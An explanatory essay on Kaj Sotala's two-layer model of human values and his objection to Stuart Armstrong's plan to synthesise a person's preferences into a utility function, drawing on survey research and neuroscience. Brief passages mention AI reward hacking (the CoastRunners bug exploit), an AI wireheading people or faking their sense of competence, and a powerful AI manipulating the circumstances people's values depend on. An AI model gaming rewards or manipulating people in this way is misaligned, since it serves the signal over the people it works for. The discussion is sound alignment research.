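# Kaj Sotala's two-layer model of human values and his objection to preference synthesis

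## Armstrong's plan to turn one person's preferences into a utility function

On 24 January 2020 Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and the psychology of human values, posted an essay on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety. He disputed a plan by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, to have an AI combine one person's preferences into a single rule for ranking outcomes. Sotala thought the plan collected conscious preferences but missed the learning process that produces them.

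Armstrong's plan is a form of value learning, in which an AI infers what people value instead of being given a finished list of goals. Such lists easily go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recall the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a learning system got a high score without finishing the course by exploiting a bug and crashing round in circles. But an AI that learns values needs some account of what they are, and Sotala complained in an earlier paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, that nobody had a satisfactory one. Most researchers start from preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), preference-based approaches dominate both theory and practice in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want.

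A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. If someone's utility function gives 5 to a quiet evening at home and 3 to a party, she prefers the evening at home. A reward signal, by contrast, is the feedback by which a learning system, such as a brain, registers that something good or bad has just happened.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI watches a person's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. This is useful because a reward function is usually much shorter than a full description of behaviour, and an AI that has one can apply it in new surroundings and outperform the person it watched. Most versions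 assume that people act optimally apart from some random noise, but real people forget things, plan badly and repeat the same mistakes.

### Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

Armstrong and his co-author Sören Mindermann model a person using two unknowns, a reward function R that represents what she wants and a planner p that turns those wants into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she does in every situation, and a pair (p, R) explains her behaviour when p(R) = π. To make the AI's task as easy as possible, they assume it knows π perfectly, so observing her further would add nothing.

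Take an invented person who eats cheesecake every evening. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever action she in fact takes in a situation and 0 to every other action. All of these explanations fit her exactly:

- She is a perfect optimiser of R_π. Her planner picks the action with the highest reward, which is by construction the one she takes. She loves cheesecake.
- She is a perfect anti-optimiser of −R_π. Each action she takes now scores −1, each alternative scores 0, and her planner picks the lowest score. She loathes cheesecake and defeats herself nightly.
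- Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces π whatever reward anyone feeds into it. She wants nothing at all.

A planner that ignores its reward function is compatible with any reward function, so behaviour alone puts no limit on what she might want. An AI that guesses can therefore guess very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann support this with a theorem from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the value a policy achieves and the best achievable value. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible, and the AI has no grounds for ruling that function out.

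Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, is not enough to identify the correct pair. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. Applying p to R gives π for any pair that explains the person, so no pair can be much simpler than π. But a programmer can build each of the three silly pairs from π with a few extra lines of code, so they are all close to the minimum complexity. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so even the correct pair has a counterpart that is about as long and assigns the person exactly opposite preferences.

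They conjecture that the correct pair is longer than the silly ones, and they offer an argument for this but no proof. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of each of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate. Judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and even within one person. The whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is a single character. The conjecture matters little, though, because Occam's razor already fails if it cannot distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

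The AI needs a normative assumption about what counts as a person's preference, because the facts about behaviour do not settle this. People agree fairly well about each other's wishes and mistakes, and since the theorem applies to them too, they must share such assumptions without having got them from observation. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the simple example of an agent that presses one button, but switches to another whenever an outsider presses a button marked X. The reader knows the agent's entire algorithm and still cannot tell whether pressing X informs the agent or hijacks it.

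### Finding the preferences

Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9" (2019) opens with a normative assumption of this kind. He stipulates that preferences are found in people's mental models, the simplified representations of a situation in which they judge one thing better than another. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gave the example of going to the cinema with or without a friend. The model contains the film, the person and whether the friend is there, and changes in the rest of the universe wouldn't affect it.

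Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because their words and actions can be misleading. People lie about what they want, and their actions don't always do what they intend, but when they knowingly lie, what they say differs from what they are modelling. The impossibility result also does not apply to mental models, because they are part of how the brain works, not of behaviour.

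An AI then has to work out what the symbols in a brain refer to, and Armstrong proposes using prediction as the test. If researchers label a neural pattern "hunger" but it predicts sex and never eating, the label is wrong. Armstrong considers interpreting the symbols more important than combining the preferences, although people argue more about how to combine them.

At any given moment a person has only a few such models in mind, so the AI must ask questions, and questions can create new preferences. To avoid this, Armstrong proposes one-step hypotheticals, which describe an imagined situation just briefly enough for the person to model it and reach a preference. The AI may say "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but it may not use a long build-up that could sway the answer. Armstrong wants single judgments. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives two examples about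 sacrificing lives for a sacred relic. One is that no mere object of sentimental value is worth a life, and the other is that a relic millions have worshipped is easily worth even ten lives. A chain of reasoning that runs through several such models is a composite preference, which the AI has to keep separate from the simple ones.

Each partial preference also gets a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Only relative weights matter. Armstrong would reduce the weight of answers about very strange situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because the concepts in the question may no longer be coherent there.

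### Combining them

A preference about one cinema trip does not cover most of the universe, so the AI next generalises. It groups similar preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds, using only that group's narrow criterion. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft everywhere.

Then come the scales. Multiply a utility function by ten and it ranks outcomes exactly as before, so two functions need a common scale before anyone can add them. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he was using mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome 1 and the average outcome 0, and that he had found no method with all the formal properties one would like. With Û for a normalised preference and w for its weight, the person's utility function is the weighted sum

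U_H = w₁Û₁ + w₂Û₂ + w₃Û₃ + …

Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have, such as "I want to be more generous". The AI combines them first, then uses them to raise or lower the weights of the preferences beneath them. To prevent loops, a meta-preference may refer only to levels below its own. A weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to be thin but also wants a delicious piece of cake. His default does not favour the long-term wish to be thin, but many people have meta-preferences that do.

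In this invented example of both steps, a person's preference for cheesecake has weight 3 and their preference for health has weight 2. Scores run from 0 to 1 to keep the sums easy. In the last column, a meta-preference against greed has halved the cheesecake weight.

| Option | Cheesecake score | Health score | Total, weights 3 and 2 | Total, weights 1.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheesecake daily | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
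| Cheesecake never | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheesecake occasionally | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The compromise wins both times, while daily cheesecake falls from second place to last. (Mean-max scaling over these three options changes the totals but neither ranking.) Armstrong expects such compromises to emerge generally, because human preferences are rarely exact opposites. He imagines an altruist with murderous urges who does charity work and plays violent online games. But the result here depends on the preferences not being exact opposites. If the occasional eater scored only 0.5 on each count, her total would be 2.5 and daily cheesecake would win.

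Armstrong later found a fault in the plain sum. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he considers someone who prefers A to B and B to C, each with weight 1. The sum puts A one point above C. Adding the preference for A over C, which the other two already imply, doubles the gap to 2. The sum can also rank an outcome above one the person prefers to it, if the less preferred outcome is favored in many other comparisons. His replacement treats each weight as a target for the gap between two outcomes and picks the utility function that minimizes the weighted sum of squared differences from those targets. With all three preferences included, the gap between A and C is 4/3. The cheesecake sum avoids this problem because both of its preferences score every option.

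Missing comparisons also cause problems under the new rule. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes and dislikes seeing either drift along a conveyor belt. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor, so the method sets the average value of each group to zero, and some positions on the belt end up with positive value. Armstrong admits that this goes against common sense. In his example, a meta-preference fixes the problem by removing every preference that does not involve the bins.

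Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, separately from preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile. If they were simply added together, a person who wants to be honest and a good friend could score well by being a superb friend and a habitual liar. He therefore suggests combining them with something like a smoothed minimum, which depends mostly on the least satisfied preference, so that the person does not lose too much on any of them. A strong meta-preference can override this default.

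### Why a utility function, and why a constructed one

Nobody's preferences look much like a utility function, and Armstrong says he has no special admiration for the format. His main reason for using one is stability, because inconsistent preferences drift. Someone may trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, and where she stops depends on the order of the offers. He expects people who gain more control over their own minds to eliminate the losses from such trades anyway, and he would rather choose a good function at the start than leave the result to chance. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations than other kinds of goal. They don't have to be simple. A strict rule-follower's function can give 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any.

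Armstrong says the utility function, U_H, is constructed rather than discovered. Some moral theories hold that a unique correct function exists, but none offers a working method for finding it, and he thinks it dangerous to build an AI on the hope that there is one. He therefore makes a limited number of openly arbitrary choices and aims for an adequate result. He would consider the whole approach a failure if a small change in those choices led to disaster. He is also wary of revising preferences until they are perfectly consistent, because very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent. His method would give an evil person an evil U_H. He also expects almost everyone to reject whatever function a machine gives them, merely because it came from a machine, and admits he cannot capture this problem within the system. He put the chance that this approach would succeed at about 10%,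 and the chance that some of its ideas would help other methods at 95%.

Some readers thought the plan had too many hand-made parts. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that image recognition advanced when researchers dropped human-designed features for bigger models and more computing power. In the interview, Armstrong answers this kind of argument by saying that an image classifier can be checked against right answers, but there are none for a synthesised preference, so more data will not reveal that the method has oversimplified somebody. That seems right, but it also means that nobody can check his own hand-made choices against right answers.

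Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should be able to do the generalising step, which turns partial preferences into full ones. Wei Dai questioned this in the comments under the agenda. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he said he has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem and suggested that an AI might first have to learn what people are doing when they do philosophy. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to the earlier step of connecting symbols to the world, and agreed that machine learning could not yet handle it.

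The answer moves the problem without making it smaller, because his method for tying symbols to the world relies on things that go together in normal human experience, and an arbitrary physical system is very far from that. Armstrong later worked on the same difficulty under the name "concept extrapolation", and in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) he placed it at "the very center" of alignment. He said there that a car in a slightly different colour is still a car, but that when an AI's whole picture of the world changes, it can be "really not clear what to do".

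## Sotala's model: conscious values as the product of a learning process

Sotala took his picture of the learning process beneath conscious preferences from two earlier essays, one about games and one about brains.

### The player and the character

The essay about games is Sarah Constantin's "Player vs. Character", which sets out an idea she credits to her husband, Andrew Rettek. In chess, the rules fix what each side can do, and the player only has to play well. In Dungeons & Dragons, a player first designs a character, choosing its strengths and weaknesses from a huge range, and can then use only that character's abilities during the game. Constantin thinks human behaviour works like Dungeons & Dragons.

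In Constantin's account, the player is the whole mind, choosing strategies below the level of awareness, and the character is what carrying out those strategies feels like from the inside. The player determines what a person notices, likes and forgets. People forget a task if it is unimportant to the strategy, and they find that they like someone if an alliance with that person would serve their interests. When people protest that they did care about a task and it just slipped their mind, Constantin thinks they are sincere, because people speak as their characters and can only infer what the player is doing from patterns in their own behaviour.

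Constantin's baby son wanted to nurse at night, and she could not have another child until she weaned him. An evolutionary psychologist might say that he was manipulating his mother to keep rivals away. She answers that the strategy belongs to the player, while the boy just misses his mother and wants milk.

Sotala bases the learning process in his model on Jacob Cannell's "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine". Cannell proposes that the brain learns all its significant mental abilities, and that little is innate beyond the learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits. The machine turns sensations into movements and keeps revising the internal program that connects them. In Cannell's idealised version, which a real brain could only approximate, the machine gives every possible program a probability proportional to its expected reward and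 updates these probabilities with each new observation.

Suppose a new employee could behave in three ways in meetings, with expected rewards of 5 for speaking up, 3 for keeping quiet and 2 for making jokes. (The numbers are invented.) She then chooses these behaviors with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Her colleagues laugh at her first suggestion, and the expected reward for speaking up falls to 1. Now the probabilities are 17%, 50% and 33%, and she will most likely keep quiet. After a few years of this, she may describe herself as a shy person.

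Sotala connects the essays by equating Constantin's player with Cannell's learning machinery. The player searches over possible programs, in this case possible minds. The character is the set of emotional responses, tastes and identities that the search has currently reached. Sotala expects even an identity that can feel permanent, such as "I am a technical person", to change if other strategies become viable.

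Sotala disagrees with Constantin about how long the search lasts. In her version, the player builds the personality fairly early in life, although she allows for later changes and mentions exposure therapy, in which harmless encounters with a feared thing gradually stop the fear. In Sotala's version, the player never stops rewriting the character. In a comment under his essay, he called the original analogy flawed on this point and suggested imagining a game that lets players reassign the points they have given a character. His examples were people whose desires change after their first child is born, and a student who tries several subjects, finds one surprisingly interesting and switches to it.

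Constantin's player also serves evolutionary fitness, the spread of a person's genes through her own children and her relatives, whereas Sotala's responds to reward. In Sotala's account, the baby therefore needs no strategy about siblings, conscious or unconscious. He has learned how to get milk and company because he finds them rewarding, and evolution explains only why they are rewarding.

### What Sotala had argued in 2016

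Sotala had already explained how fitness relates to reward in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. An animal cannot observe how an action will affect its number of descendants, so it cannot directly aim to have more of them. Evolution instead favours animals that find rewarding the behaviour that tends to increase their fitness. Sotala cites simulations by Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing useful for their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function rewarded them for learning simple skills in that period, because they needed those skills later. This may be why children enjoy play.

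The paper uses reinforcement learning's distinction between reward and value. Reward is what a system receives now, whereas the value of a situation is the future reward the system expects from it, given how it will behave. Sotala defined human values as mental representations that carry the brain's learned estimates of future reward. More exactly, they are concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and which she has come to value for their own sake. Affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept, contains at least part of the estimate.

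In one of his examples, a person who fears snakes turns down trips to the zoo. She may become anxious about being invited there, and later about any occasion where someone might invite her. To use invented numbers again, if meeting a snake has a value of −8 and each step away from it halves the number, the zoo gets −4, the invitation −2 and the occasion −1. A learning program passes value back from one state to the states before it in the same way. Affect also changes with the state of the body, as an estimate of reward should. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when deprived of salt they start to want it even before tasting it again.

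Sotala's complaint about utility functions in that paper leads directly to his later disagreement with Armstrong. A utility function records what someone prefers but not why. American law, for example, once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After people began to fly aeroplanes through it, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred unlimited ownership could not have predicted whether they would accept this, but someone who knew why they wanted control of the air might have.

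In the 2016 paper, Sotala used "values" to mean the learned concepts themselves, most of which would belong to the character. In the 2020 essay, he uses the word for a deeper set of rewards that the learning process pursues, and he treats conscious opinions as strategies for getting them. The process, which attached feelings to concepts in the paper, now also produces identities and uses reasoning to defend conclusions it has already reached. By the essay, he has become less sure what to do with the theory. The paper proposed that an AI could map a person's sources of reward, then her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and work out her preferences from that map, but he ends the essay by saying that he is confused.

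### The survey about reporters

Sotala objects to preference synthesis because "everything in it is based on the character level". His main example comes from Armstrong's post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. Pollsters asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to report from the United States, and whether American reporters should be free to report from the Soviet Union. The share who agreed depended heavily on which question came first.

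| Question | Communist reporters first | American reporters first |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters in the US | 36% | 73% |
| American reporters in the USSR | 66% | 90% |

Armstrong dates the answers to 1950, the year Hyman and Sheatsley published them. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) dates the experiment itself to 1948 and gives 37% where Armstrong has 36%.

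Armstrong concludes that most of these people had no settled value on the matter. They mildly favored both press freedom and nationalism, and the first question brought one of these to mind more strongly than the other. He thinks asking which answer was the real one is a mistake. Someone has to choose how to fill this gap in people's values, and he warns that a powerful AI could do so by manipulating the circumstances that those values depend on.

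Sotala agrees that people's values are underdefined, but he does not think this survey shows it. In his model, changing the order of the two questions changes what kinds of information the learning process uses when it selects a strategy, so it produces a different opinion even though the deeper rewards stay the same.

Survey researchers have their own explanation, which Schuman and Ludwig called a norm of even-handedness. A person asked only about communist reporters thinks about communists and says no. When she is then asked about American reporters in Russia, she notices that both sides want the same thing and that granting it to only one would be unfair, so she says no again. If she is asked about the American reporters first, she says yes, and then leans towards saying yes to the communists out of fairness.

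Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. In *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, Tom Smith split their results by how people had answered the question about communists. From his counts we can calculate how many people gave each pair of answers.

| Answers | Communist reporters first (174 people) | American reporters first (170 people) |
|---|---|---|
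| Allow both | 57% | 74% |
| Allow neither | 33% | 14% |
| Allow only American reporters | 9% | 9% |
| Allow only communist reporters | 1% | 3% |

(The column headings in Smith's table contradict his text. The figures here follow the text, which agrees with the 1948 result.)

About nine in ten people treated the two sides alike, whichever question came first. The order mainly affected whether they said yes to both or no to both. But 57% of the people who heard the communist question first would admit communist reporters, while 83% of those who heard the American question first would admit American ones. So at least a quarter of the public would have favoured their own side if asked each question without having answered the other first, whereas only 9% did so when they answered both.

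The same norm appears with other subjects. In a 1982 survey, 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured a year of compulsory national service for young men when that question came first, but only 33.1% did when it followed a question about young women. In *Conditional Order Effects*, Smith (1982) found that the drop came entirely or mostly from people who opposed service for women.

Stark and colleagues tested the explanation with a pair of questions from 1947, about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. If even-handedness causes the effect, it should appear only where people already favour one of the two groups. Between 2013 and 2015 the researchers put the questions to 11 samples in ten countries. In seven samples people favoured one group, and the expected shift appeared in all of these except Iceland. In the other four, from Germany,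 Norway and Sweden, people rated unions and businesses about equally and the order made no difference. In the United States the shifts were about five percentage points, roughly half the 1947 shift for businesses.

This fits part of what Sotala says. People can give different answers without any change in what they care about, because the second question raises a consideration that the first did not. Other research supports the general idea. According to *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, many people answer an attitude question from a sample of their relevant beliefs, and earlier questions affect which beliefs come to mind. Smith reports a Chicago survey in which some people answered questions about the government's responsibilities before a question on welfare, while others first answered questions about economic individualism. Among those who agreed strongly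 that the government had such responsibilities, 78% of the first group wanted more welfare spending, compared with 53% of the second.

But the even-handedness explanation uses only distrust of communists, sympathy for American reporters and a belief in fairness, which all belong to the character because people can state them. The pollsters did not measure deeper rewards, and Sotala is assuming that these stayed the same. Armstrong's word "underdefined" does not explain much either, since no one could have used it to predict a shift in Canada and none in Sweden. Still, Armstrong seems right that neither answer is the true one. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that a factual question has a true answer, which researchers can in principle check elsewhere, but an opinion question does not.

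The survey poses another problem for Armstrong's method, whose one-step hypotheticals are supposed to be too brief to sway anyone. The pollsters' questions were also brief, yet a single earlier question moved the answers by as much as 37 points.

### Generosity and consistency

Armstrong could respond that a preference for fairness is a meta-preference, which his method accounts for. Sotala uses his second case to challenge this part of the method because, as far as he can tell, Armstrong's meta-preferences all belong to the character too.

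Sotala applies the model to two of Armstrong's examples, "I want to be more generous" and "I want to have consistent preferences". A person might want to be more generous because the learning process has learned that people admire generosity and predicts that they will treat her better for it. She might want consistent preferences because consistency is a useful rule of thumb, and because it supports her identity as a logical thinker, which she maintains for the social benefits it is predicted to bring. Sotala offers these as possible explanations and gives no evidence that they are correct.

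If this account is correct, preference synthesis has a problem. Armstrong's AI uses meta-preferences to correct ordinary preferences. In the earlier example, a wish not to be greedy halved the weight of the preference for cheesecake. Sotala would say that the meta-preference has no more authority than the preference it corrects, since the learning process selected both as strategies for obtaining reward. If the person moved somewhere where nobody minded greed, the process might drop the wish, and the preference for cheesecake would regain its full weight.

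His 2016 paper suggests a reply by distinguishing instrumental values, which lose their appeal once they stop leading to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which people keep even then. A child may learn generosity because adults praise it and still be generous at sixty, when nobody is watching. By the paper's definition, her generosity has become an intrinsic value. A meta-preference with a social origin may therefore no longer be only a strategy.

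### What would count against the model

We can explain almost any behaviour as a strategy of the player. If someone forgets an appointment, we can say it was unimportant to the player, and if she remembers it, that it was important. Generosity can be a way to win admiration, and meanness a way to save money. We have no reason to believe an account that fits every outcome equally well. Kalton and Schuman made a similar point about psychological theories of question order. It is hard to know whether such a theory has done more than fit one result after the fact until researchers can use it to predict results, or at least apply it to many existing ones.

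Survey researchers have had to question explanations of this kind. Americans are less willing to allow abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they have just answered a question about abortion in the case of a serious birth defect. Both leading explanations work only if people consider the birth defect the better reason. But Stark and colleagues found that people in Denmark, Norway and Sweden accepted the two reasons about equally, and the effect still appeared in all three countries, reaching 10.7 points in Norway. They concluded that this challenges both explanations, perhaps in other countries as well.

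Sotala accepted the same standard in 2016, when he listed testability among the requirements for a theory of human values. He called vague models useless for practical design work and admitted that his own framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions. He also said it would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas, choosing whatever gives the best overall result. The 2020 essay does not supply the missing predictions, and it makes the framework harder to test by putting the player where nobody can observe it directly.

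The model could still make predictions if someone specified the rewards beforehand. If a group of people are generous for the sake of admiration, they should gradually give less once they learn that nobody will ever find out, and arguments for generosity should do little to stop the decline. If this and many other supposed strategies showed no such decline, that would count against the model, unless its defenders could say in advance which values had become intrinsic. Cannell's part is easier to test. Evidence that people are born with many detailed preferences would undermine his claim that so little is innate, though there could still be two layers.

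Even-handedness shows how easily the model can avoid being refuted. In the 2014 American survey on unions and businesses, people gave matching answers even though the survey was online and no interviewer was present. This counts against a strategic account in which people match their answers to look fair to the interviewer. A defender could reply that the player learned the habit of fairness around other people and keeps it up in private, which is plausible but could be said of any result. To rule anything out, Sotala would have to specify what the player finds rewarding, and when a reader pressed him on this, he replied that he had only guesses.

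## What the underlying process aims at, and whether it can change

Sotala drew on psychotherapy and the psychology of motivation to guess what the player finds rewarding. He considers several candidates in his essay because, if people shared a small set of basic values, an AI could learn those instead of their changeable opinions.

### Feelings as the goal

According to the NEDERA model, a therapy framework, people are trying to avoid nine feelings: alone, bad, helpless, hopeless, inadequate, insignificant, worthless, and two kinds of lost, one disoriented and the other empty. P. J. Eby reached a similar list through his work with people on self-image problems. He traced lifelong low self-esteem to three judgments: that one is bad or malicious, foolish or incapable, or selfish or irresponsible. Someone whose parents treated forgetfulness as irresponsible may spend her adult life proving that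 she is reliable, and feel unsatisfied each time she succeeds. Eby suggests an evolutionary reason, since our ancestors risked ostracism if others judged them this way. Both lists come from work with people who sought help, so they may describe distress better than ordinary motivation.

Sotala accepts the lists for the sake of argument, but he doesn't think avoiding these feelings can be the only goal, because that would lead to wireheading. Wireheading means getting the reward signal or a good feeling directly, without the outcome it normally tracks. Suppose an AI's goal is to make a lonely man feel less alone. It could help him find friends, or it could alter his brain so that he feels loved while still alone. If only the feeling counts, the second option is just as good and may be easier.

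This is a good reason not to give an AI such a goal, but it does not show that the brain has a different one. Evolution could have built a brain that pursues a feeling and is open to shortcuts, and drug addiction suggests that it did. But a brain that learns from reward doesn't have to want every shortcut. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the example of cigarettes, which he has always avoided because he doesn't want to become addicted. If he smoked, the reward would probably teach him to want more, but whether he starts depends on the desires he has now. A person could refuse a wireheading machine for the same reason. Byrnes doesn't find this very reassuring about AI, because he thinks continued learning tends to bring a system's desires closer to whatever its reward function actually rewards, including any loopholes.

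Sotala's other objection is that the learning process also learns when to produce the painful feelings. If it predicts that feeling irresponsible will make a student finish her essay, it can make her feel irresponsible until she does. The feeling is then a means of getting the essay done, so avoiding it can hardly be the purpose of the whole process.

Avoidance also leaves much of what people do unexplained. Sotala observes that happy people don't seem to do less than unhappy ones, and that people free of guilt may do more than those driven by it. He therefore turns to self-determination theory, which he calls the mainstream model of human motivation. It names three basic needs: autonomy, or a sense of control over one's behaviour; competence, or growing skill at tasks one cares about; and relatedness, or belonging with other people. Combining this with the earlier lists, he suggests that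 the brain first avoids bad feelings and then pursues whatever it has come to associate with good ones. This would explain why parents look after their children even when it is unpleasant. But he thinks good feelings have the same problem as bad ones, since an AI could give someone a feeling of competence by handing her puzzles that solve themselves.

A reader then proposed satisfying both layers by giving the player pleasure and the character everything else it wants. Sotala doubted that pleasure is what the player is after. He has found himself not using techniques that he knew would make him happy. A friend of his can enter the jhanas, intensely pleasant states that some meditators learn to reach, but says that pure bliss gets boring and that the effort is better spent on something meaningful. People who get the job they wanted are often soon dissatisfied again, as if the player had changed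 what it was aiming for. Sotala also worried that a contented player might stop updating the character, so that someone who moved house would never form habits to suit the new one.

These are anecdotes, and a simpler explanation for the friend's reluctance is that jhanas take effort. But they count against the view that people pursue pleasure and only need to be shown where to find it. In the same reply, Sotala guessed that the player has something like a thousand criteria, which no brief description could capture.

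### A player without values

By the end of the essay, Sotala doubts that the player has values at all. The player receives a stream of rewards and adjusts behaviour to get more of them. He compares calling this a value to saying that a neuron "values" releasing neurotransmitters. The player has no concept of human extinction or wireheading, and perhaps none of personal survival. Only the character can think about such things, although the player selects those thoughts by criteria it does not understand.

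Sotala suspects that the lower layer's values are even less defined and more changeable than the opinions above it, because learning may partly rewrite the reward and optimisation mechanisms. He had hoped that the lower layer would be more stable. He concludes that whatever resembles human values exists at "some hybrid level" containing parts of the player and parts of the character, if anyone can separate the two.

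This weakens his claim that the survey about reporters left people's deeper values untouched. A reward mechanism might stay constant during an interview and still change over twenty years. But if the player has nothing we could call values, it is hard to say what stayed the same other than the mechanism itself.

### Byrnes's fixed circuits

Byrnes replied under the essay that the player is real but much simpler than Sotala supposed. He identified the character with the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, and the player with the structures beneath it. In his account, the cortex receives sensory data, and the structures beneath it occasionally signal that something good, bad or important is happening. The cortex builds a model of the world and uses it to bring about more of the good things.

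Byrnes's usual example is fear of spiders. In *Inner alignment in the brain* he describes a second visual system in the midbrain that detects a black scuttling shape, turns the head, raises the heart rate and makes the person flinch. The cortex receives signals about both the spider and the reaction, and learns that spiders are scary. Later, imagining a spider can make the heart race. Byrnes admits he has no good evidence for the spider detector. When researchers showed pictures of spiders to a person with working midbrain vision but no visual cortex, nothing happened. He thinks, mainly from introspection, that they should have used a video of a moving spider.

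He disagreed with Sotala about whether the rewards can change. He argued that a circuit somewhere in the brain calculates how guilty, angry or happy a person should feel, using inputs from the body, the cortex and other emotion circuits. The inputs change all the time, but he didn't expect the calculation to change.

As an invented example, suppose the rule for fear is to add the midbrain's response to what a person sees and the cortex's prediction. When a frightened person sees a spider, her midbrain contributes 3 and her cortex contributes 6, for a total of 9. After exposure therapy, her cortex contributes only 1, so the total falls to 4. The therapy has made her much less afraid without changing the rule.

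Byrnes thinks this is why emotional change can look like a change in the rewards themselves. The emotion circuits cannot detect whether someone is in debt or has just won a promotion, so they depend heavily on the cortex. When the cortex predicts fear, they produce fear, which confirms the prediction. Such loops can sustain a self-destructive habit of thought for decades. On this account, the changes therapists report do not require the reward machinery to change.

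He also argued that these circuits cannot represent ideas such as fairness or virtue. The cortex builds its concepts from experience and stores each in neurons that nobody could identify in advance, so the genes cannot connect a reward directly to the neurons for "fairness". The player can therefore have only simple preferences, such as less pain, and preferences about the emotions a person imagines in other people.

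### How Byrnes has revised the account

Byrnes has since changed where he divides the brain. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, separates a Learning Subsystem from a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain by volume. Its output is useless at first, and all its knowledge is learned. It includes the cortex and also the amygdala, which he had earlier counted among the subcortical emotion circuits. The Steering Subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it contains reactions and drives that the genes specify. He now holds that all motivation ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem, "no exceptions". A goal such as getting out of debt still needs both subsystems, because only the Learning Subsystem has the concept of debt.

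Byrnes then has to explain why people feel ashamed or indignant about things that only the learned part can recognise. An essay in the magazine Asterisk illustrates his answer with a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The steering circuits can't recognise a colleague, but Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains many small predictors, called Thought Assessors, each trained to predict one steering reaction. For example, a baby laughs when it detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter, and years later a joke can set it off. The essay estimates that there are perhaps hundreds to thousands of these predictors, and calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

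Compassion works in a similar way. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the brainstem recognises other people by crude signs such as faces and voices. While those signs are present, a predictor learns what a person in distress is like. The predictor keeps operating when they are absent, so people can care about someone they have only read about. It also stops learning then, so thinking about absent people doesn't gradually erode compassion. Byrnes develops this in the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which traces friendship, spite and the sense of justice to innate social drives.

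The steering circuits do not contain the idea of fairness, but they may contain drives without which nobody would care about it. Byrnes describes four social rewards in *Social drives 1*. Sympathy Reward makes a person want her friends to be happy, and Schadenfreude Reward makes her want her enemies to suffer. Approval Reward makes her want her friends to think well of her, and Provocation Reward makes her want to pick fights with her enemies.

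Approval Reward fits Sotala's explanation of why someone might want to be more generous. But Sympathy Reward would also make that person generous, and then their wish to help would be close to what it appears to be.

### How fixed is fixed?

In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes suggested that the lower circuits may change according to rewiring rules. One such rule might be that if calm follows the spider reaction within three seconds, the reaction will be weaker next time. He assumed that rules like this exist but was not sure. He distinguished this rewiring from learning because evolution built it into the circuit in advance and it isn't aimed at matching any truth about the world.

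Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, take a similar position. They note that puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the strengths of competing drives. They compare this to updating the variables in a company's software, whereas the cortex learns more like a neural network, by gradually adjusting its connections. This supports a limited form of Sotala's claim that the reward mechanisms may be partly rewritten, since a teenager's rewards do differ from a child's. But the evidence here is for kinds of change that evolution prepared, and it doesn't support the idea that a person's experiences can create entirely new basic rewards.

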